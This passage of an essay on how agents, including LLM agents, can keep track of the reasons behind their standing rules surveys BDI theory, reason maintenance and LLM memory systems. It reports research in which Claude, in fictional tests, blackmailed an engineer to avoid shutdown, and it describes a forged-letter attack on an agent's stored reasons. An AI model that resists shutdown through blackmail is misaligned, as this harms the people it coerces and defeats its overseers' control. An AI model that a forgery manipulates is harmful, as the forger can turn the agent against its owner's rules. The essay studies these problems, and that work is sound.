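If the hire firm's conversations had given the insurance as the reason for each refusal, the model could have learned the reason along with the rule. Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations can change behaviour substantially. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goal through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

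To get these better transcripts, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents in the world. They deleted the instructions before training. The trained model therefore learned to reason as the instructions had called for, and gained reasons for what it did, without seeing the instructions that had produced those reasons.

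The most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. None of them contained a temptation for the AI itself. About 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to around 1 per cent, the same level reached with 85 million tokens of temptation transcripts. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on temptation cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

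Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why good behaviour makes sense, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. But besides giving better reasons, the rewriting could have improved the replies in other ways, such as making them more careful or consistent. The researchers also used "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, which may differ from what leads the model to act.

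They did consider whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without being guided by it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled it more accurately also blackmailed less often. That is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and behavior.

None of this shows whether conduct learned with a reason would stop when the reason lapsed. The blackmail tests couldn't show it, because the case against blackmail is unlikely to lapse. The hire firm's rule would make a better test. Researchers could adapt the test with two summaries of the Python rule by training one copy of the model on conversations that mention the insurance and another on conversations that don't. They would then tell both copies about the new policy. If the first copy recited the reason, acknowledged the new policy and still refused,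 its intention would be self-sustaining.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another team at Anthropic gave a less hopeful account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because training with reasons can work much better than training on cases and still fail to generalise to many situations. Lindsey summarises the team's experience without comparing the two methods, so the statement isn't evidence that reasons make no difference. But it counts against assuming that results from three kinds of fictional temptation will hold everywhere.

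Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the reasons they state explain less of why they act. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which might reveal a disposition that the model doesn't mention. These methods couldn't tell the two hire firms' models apart, since both have the same weights, so anyone who wanted to know why either model refuses second drivers would still have to ask the firm that trained it.

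## Can an artificial agent be built to remember why it intends something?

The hire firm could have kept its reason outside the model, in a file next to the rule against second drivers, so that the software could connect the two when the insurance changed. Computer scientists have worked on such designs since the 1970s. The older designs, for agents that follow explicit rules, show most clearly what it takes for a commitment to depend on its reason.

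### Goals that depend on a condition

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, analysed intention by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it wants p to become true, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't give up the goal before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will. They also defined goals that are persistent relative to a condition, q. An agent may give up such a goal if it comes to believe that q is false, even if p is still possible. The condition can be a fact about the world or another of the agent's goals.

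For Mara's rule, p has to be something that isn't true yet, such as "I have reached the end of my driving life without lending the car again." Without q, she can drop the rule only if she gives up driving or has already broken it. The insurer's letter has nothing to do with either, so she would go on refusing even if she read it carefully and remembered the crash perfectly. If q is "My policy covers only me," she will believe q is false once she reads the letter, and she may then drop the rule.

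But the definition doesn't require the owner to drop the goal when q is false. It only forbids dropping a goal too early, so an owner who agreed that q was false and kept the goal anyway would still satisfy it. A designer who wants lapsed reasons to end commitments has to add a requirement that the agent drop the goal, or at least reconsider it, when q fails.

The designer also has to choose q well. Suppose Mara's new policy covers other drivers but makes her pay the first £2,000 of any claim. "My policy covers only me" is then false, even though a borrower's crash would still cost her a lot. "A borrower's crash would leave me with a large bill" is closer to what worries her, but it is harder to check against an insurer's letter.

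An agent can also satisfy the definition without being able to say what q is. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, points out that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designers, not as a logic for agents to reason with. A simple program that deletes the lending rule whenever a code in the insurance file changes would meet the specification, because it gives up the intention when the rationale is false, but it could not tell the neighbour why it had been refusing him.

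The theory also has trouble with repeated actions. Creel reports Munindar Singh's objection that, under the theory, an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row, because it has to believe that what it intends hasn't happened yet. If two neighbours asked for the car one after the other, Mara could intend to refuse only the first. Creel revises the definitions to remove this problem.

### How firmly to hold on

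In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intentions as basic, alongside beliefs and desires, which lets them compare several degrees of commitment. The table lists the three degrees they define and adds Cohen and Levesque's condition q.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Mara after reading the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | Keeps refusing |
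| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that it can | Keeps refusing, because she still can |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the outcome as a goal | Depends on whether the letter changes her goals |
| Relative to q | it believes it has succeeded, can't succeed, or q is false | May stop |

Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded, because only that belief would release it from its intention. They admit that this theorem is less useful than one would like, partly because it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

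Rao and Georgeff regard commitment relative to a condition as a kind of open-mindedness. For Mara the two differ in practice. An open-minded agent needs some other process to revise its goals, and they don't say what that process should respond to, whereas an agent whose commitment names q can tell which news matters.

Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It can change its ends, but it won't reconsider a means once it has chosen one. If Mara were this kind of agent, she would keep refusing even though she no longer needs to, because she still wants to avoid the bill and refusing is still possible.

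How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends partly on how fast its world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time deliberating. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better as long as planning took little time, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had vanished.

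These agents could see the whole grid without effort, so an agent that reconsidered could immediately tell whether its hole was still there. Mara, however, can reconsider every week and learn nothing if she doesn't know that her rule depends on her insurance. With q on record, she could also decide how often to check, which would be about once a year for a policy that renews annually.

### Withdrawing a rule when its support fails

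Reason maintenance stores each thing an agent accepts together with the justifications for it. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes a system he developed in 1979. Its items can be beliefs, desires, rules or procedures, so they could include intentions. An item is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. Each reason lists which items must be in and which must be out for it to support its own item.

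Mara's rule would need four items:

| Item | Recorded reason | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The insurer has extended the cover | None until the letter arrives | Out | In |
| B. The policy covers only Mara | Holds as long as A is out | In | Out |
| C. Mara would pay for a borrower's crash | Holds if B is in | In | Out |
| D. Refuse to lend the car | Holds if C is in | In | Out |

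The withdrawal then goes as follows.

1. The letter arrives, and Mara enters A as a fact that needs no further support.
2. The system finds that B's only reason required A to be out, so it moves B out.
3. C depended on B and has no other reason, so C goes out.
4. D depended on C and has no other reason, so the system withdraws the rule.

If Mara had also recorded "I need the car at short notice" as a reason for D, the system would have kept the rule, because it withdraws an item only when its last reason fails. Mara could then have truthfully told the neighbour which reason had lapsed and which still held.

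Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Suppose Mara refuses only because she values self-reliance, and values self-reliance only because she is used to refusing. The system would accept neither, because each depends only on the other. A self-sustaining intention can therefore survive only if someone enters it as a basic item that needs no reason. An agent whose summary contains only "Use Python 3.11" holds that rule in much the same way.

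Harman, who objected to cluttering the mind with old justifications, thought a person may keep a belief until she has a special reason to drop it. Doyle replies that his system can work like that too, if the designer gives each item an extra reason that holds unless someone has directly challenged the item. But that would restore Mara's original problem. A letter about insurance doesn't directly challenge a rule about lending, so D would stay in after all its other support had gone.

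The withdrawal is reliable only once A is in the system. Doyle's program doesn't process the meaning of its items, so someone else has to read the letter and recognise that it amounts to A.

Soar, an architecture for building agents out of if-then rules, tracks support more coarsely. It divides a task into subtasks, and an agent working on a subtask may need to remember results after the situation that produced them has changed, so the results can be out of date. In 2003 Robert Wray and John Laird described a remedy in which Soar keeps, for each subtask, a single list of the outside facts on which the remembered results depend. If any of these facts changes, Soar discards the whole subtask and restarts it if the agent still needs it.

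Suppose a Soar agent is preparing Mara's reply to the neighbour. It has worked out that he wouldn't be insured and has looked up when she next needs the car. If the policy changes, the agent throws away both results, although what it found in her diary is still correct. It repeats some work but doesn't have to track what each result depends on. But the method covers only subtasks. A lasting rule like Mara's would belong at the top level, where a remembered item stays until some rule explicitly removes it.

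### Linking a language model's intentions to their sources

Unlike Doyle's program, a language model can recognise that a letter about insurance bears on a rule about lending. But it often lacks a dependable store, since compaction can remove a rule or the reason for it. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a store of intentions called PRO-MEMORY for agents that act without waiting for a request. Each entry contains an objective, a condition for acting on it if the user has given one, a label for whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the observations that support it.

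When something new happens, the language model compares it with the stored intentions it might affect and rereads the linked observations. It then decides to act, wait or look for a missing fact, or concludes that the user's aim has already been met or withdrawn. The software removes a one-time intention after the agent has acted on it, which should prevent commission errors.

Bei and colleagues tested the system with five language models on two benchmarks. PM-Bench simulates a week in 80 steps. The agent has to carry out earlier requests at the right time and notice when later instructions cancel or reschedule them. The main score, F1, combines the share of due actions that the agent took with the share of its actions that were due, and a perfect agent scores 1. ProactiveBench contains 233 events from people's coding and writing sessions, and the agent has to judge when to offer help.

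| Average F1 over five models | PM-Bench | ProactiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| No memory system | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Strongest rival overall, which gives the agent selected reminders | 0.695 | 0.621 |
| PRO-MEMORY | 0.732 | 0.723 |

When run on Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent took 46 actions at the wrong time on PM-Bench without a memory system, 13 with the reminders and 6 with PRO-MEMORY. With PRO-MEMORY, it carried out 64 per cent of its intentions on time, compared with 48 per cent without a memory system.

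Part of PRO-MEMORY's advantage came from an optional component that learns from the evaluator's feedback, which the rival systems didn't receive. Bei and colleagues reran three of the models without that component, and PRO-MEMORY still beat the best rival in every comparison. Its average lead was 11.5 points (hundredths of F1) on ProactiveBench, which tests judging when to offer help, but only 1.9 on PM-Bench, which tests carrying out delayed requests and is closer to Mara's case.

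When the agent, running on Haiku 4.5, read the same amount of recent material instead of the observations linked to each intention, its PM-Bench score fell by 8.45 points and its rate of wrongly timed actions more than doubled. So the agent benefited from seeing where an intention came from, not just from having more to read. Discarding the stored intentions at each new event lowered the score by only about 2 points, possibly because the model could still find old requests in its own record. If so, the benchmark understates how much storing intentions would help once that record has been compacted.

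In one test example, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time, and the user later cancels the call. PRO-MEMORY did not propose the call early when related messages arrived, deleted the intention when the user cancelled, and proposed nothing at the original time. Two rival systems proposed the call too early and kept the cancelled intention, and one of them later proposed the call again.

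The user in this example says that the call is off, but Mara's insurer doesn't tell anyone to start lending her car. PM-Bench didn't test whether an agent notices that a reason has lapsed when nobody cancels the instruction. The linked observations also may not contain a reason. The link would preserve Mara's reason if she had told her agent, "Don't lend my car, nobody else is insured," but if she had said only "Don't lend my car," it would preserve only proof that she gave the order.

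### Records with conditions and review dates

In *Neither Layer Alone*, Shen (2026) proposes a fuller record for each commitment. Besides the intended action, it would include the conditions under which the commitment remains valid, the beliefs and earlier actions it depends on, its source, a review or expiry date, any uncertainty, and a history of revisions. The two designs would store Mara's rule differently.

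| | PRO-MEMORY | Shen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Refuse to lend the car | Refuse to lend the car |
| Source | Link to Mara's instruction | Mara's instruction, given after the crash |
| Depends on | No separate entry | The policy covers only Mara |
| When to end it | When Mara withdraws it or there is evidence that she has | When the policy covers other drivers |
| When to check it | When a new event seems relevant | At the next renewal, as well as when relevant news arrives |

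The validity condition serves the same purpose as Cohen and Levesque's q. Unlike q, the review date prompts the agent to check even if it has received no news. If the insurer's letter went to an address the agent can't read, a date in the calendar would still lead the agent to look at the policy.

Shen argues that an agent needs such information. Suppose two agents each hold the instruction "email the vendor after confirming approval." The first agent's approval still stands, but a later decision has overruled the second's. If neither record contains the approval's date or the later decision, the same model will do the same thing in both cases, and Shen concludes that it must be wrong in at least one. The argument resembles the case of two hire firms whose identical models had different reasons behind them. But it assumes that the agent can't look up the approval. An agent that checked whether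 the approval still stood before every email would act correctly both times, though it would do unnecessary work when nothing had changed. Shen's argument is strongest where checking takes a lot of work or the original source has disappeared.

Shen did not test any of this. PRO-MEMORY's results support keeping intentions linked to their sources, but they don't show that adding validity conditions or review dates would help further.

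### What storing a reason costs

Writing down "Only Mara is insured" takes almost no space. Checking whether it is still true takes more work, and the amount depends on how often the agent checks. If an assistant has 200 standing rules and takes 50 actions a day, checking every rule before every action would mean 10,000 checks a day, while reviewing each rule once a year would mean about four a week.

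Keeping track of support also takes computation. According to Doyle, when every reason depends only on items being in, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs the reasons mention, so doubling that number could make an update take eight times as long. Reasons that depend on something being out, like the one for B, can require far more computation. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors thought the benefits weren't worth this computation, because people seldom lose the justification for a belief. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors hadn't calculated how much computation was needed, and that Gärdenfors's alternative, ranking beliefs by how hard they are to give up, would probably need at least as much if the ranking carried the same information.

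PRO-MEMORY limits its token use by assessing no more than eight intentions at each step. On PM-Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used 1.61 million tokens, and the reminder system used 28 per cent more. Simpler memory systems used fewer tokens but scored at least 9.8 points lower. A designer could reduce token use further by giving review dates only to rules that depend on changeable facts, so the rule against mixing two cleaning products wouldn't have one.

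### Wrong records and forged ones

A record can be wrong even if the agent knows exactly where it came from. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a commercial memory system that saves the original conversation before extracting facts from it, and keeps each fact linked to its source. Joshi stresses that the link shows only that the source supports the fact, not that the fact is true. If Mara misread her policy when she made the rule, the agent could preserve her mistake for years.

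Joshi also lists ways a stored memory can go wrong after a correct start. The system might alter a date when it extracts a fact, miss a later correction, or apply one person's information to another. Mara's agent could read the neighbour's insurance letter, mistake it for Mara's, and start lending out an uncovered car. Keeping the original letter would let her find the error later by checking the name on it.

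Linking a rule to its reason lets an agent drop the rule when the reason no longer holds, but it also gives a dishonest person a new way to defeat the rule. Suppose someone who wants the car sends the agent a forged letter saying the insurance now covers any driver. If the agent has stored only "Don't lend the car," the letter is irrelevant and the rule stands, but if it has also stored the reason, the letter appears to report a change that should end the rule.

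A designer could reduce this risk by having the agent confirm such news with the insurer, and by having a failed condition only suspend a rule until Mara approves the change. The agent shouldn't be able to rewrite the original reason, and should add corrections as separate entries with their own sources. These precautions delay the end of lapsed rules, which is usually acceptable for lending a car, but could do more harm than the forgery if a rule blocks urgent medical treatment.

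### A reason on file that does no work

An agent might store the right reason and still act because of something else. Doyle notes that a system can record reasons without always using them, and describes later programs that consult them only when convenient. A language-model agent might also recite a stored reason when asked, even though its training or other parts of its record determined what it did.

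*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) shows that an agent can keep behaving in a way its written description no longer calls for. The agent began with a file describing it as careful and alert to uncertainty. Tallam changed the file to call for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of users who liked those answers, and then restored the original file. Another language model scored how decisive the agent's replies were on five difficult tasks. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 with the original file back in place, so 68 per cent of the increase remained.

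The restored file alone suggested a careful agent, but the memories were also written down, and someone who read both might have predicted the result. The experiment was small and concerned the agent's style, not its reasons for an intention. Still, it shows that restoring one part of a record may not restore the behavior that once went with it.

A more direct test would adapt the earlier test with two summaries of the Python rule, but give both agents a reason. For the rule against lending the car, one agent's record would give the reason "nobody else is insured" and the other's "Mara needs the car at short notice." If the stored reasons guide what the agents do, only the first agent should question the rule after reading a genuine letter extending the insurance cover. If both still refuse, or both offer the neighbour the keys, the stored reasons aren't guiding what they do.

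Researchers would also need to know when the agent recorded its reason. An agent that writes down its reason when it adopts a rule preserves some evidence of why it did so. If it writes the reason down a month later because someone asks, it may be inventing a plausible explanation, as Mara did with her clutch, and in the file that explanation will look like one recorded at the time.

Designers can have ordinary software act on a stored reason. When the policy changes, the software could suspend the rule and stop showing it to the model, as Doyle's system moved D out. This works for a rule that exists only in the record, but a model that learned the rule in training, as the hire firm's did, may keep following it.
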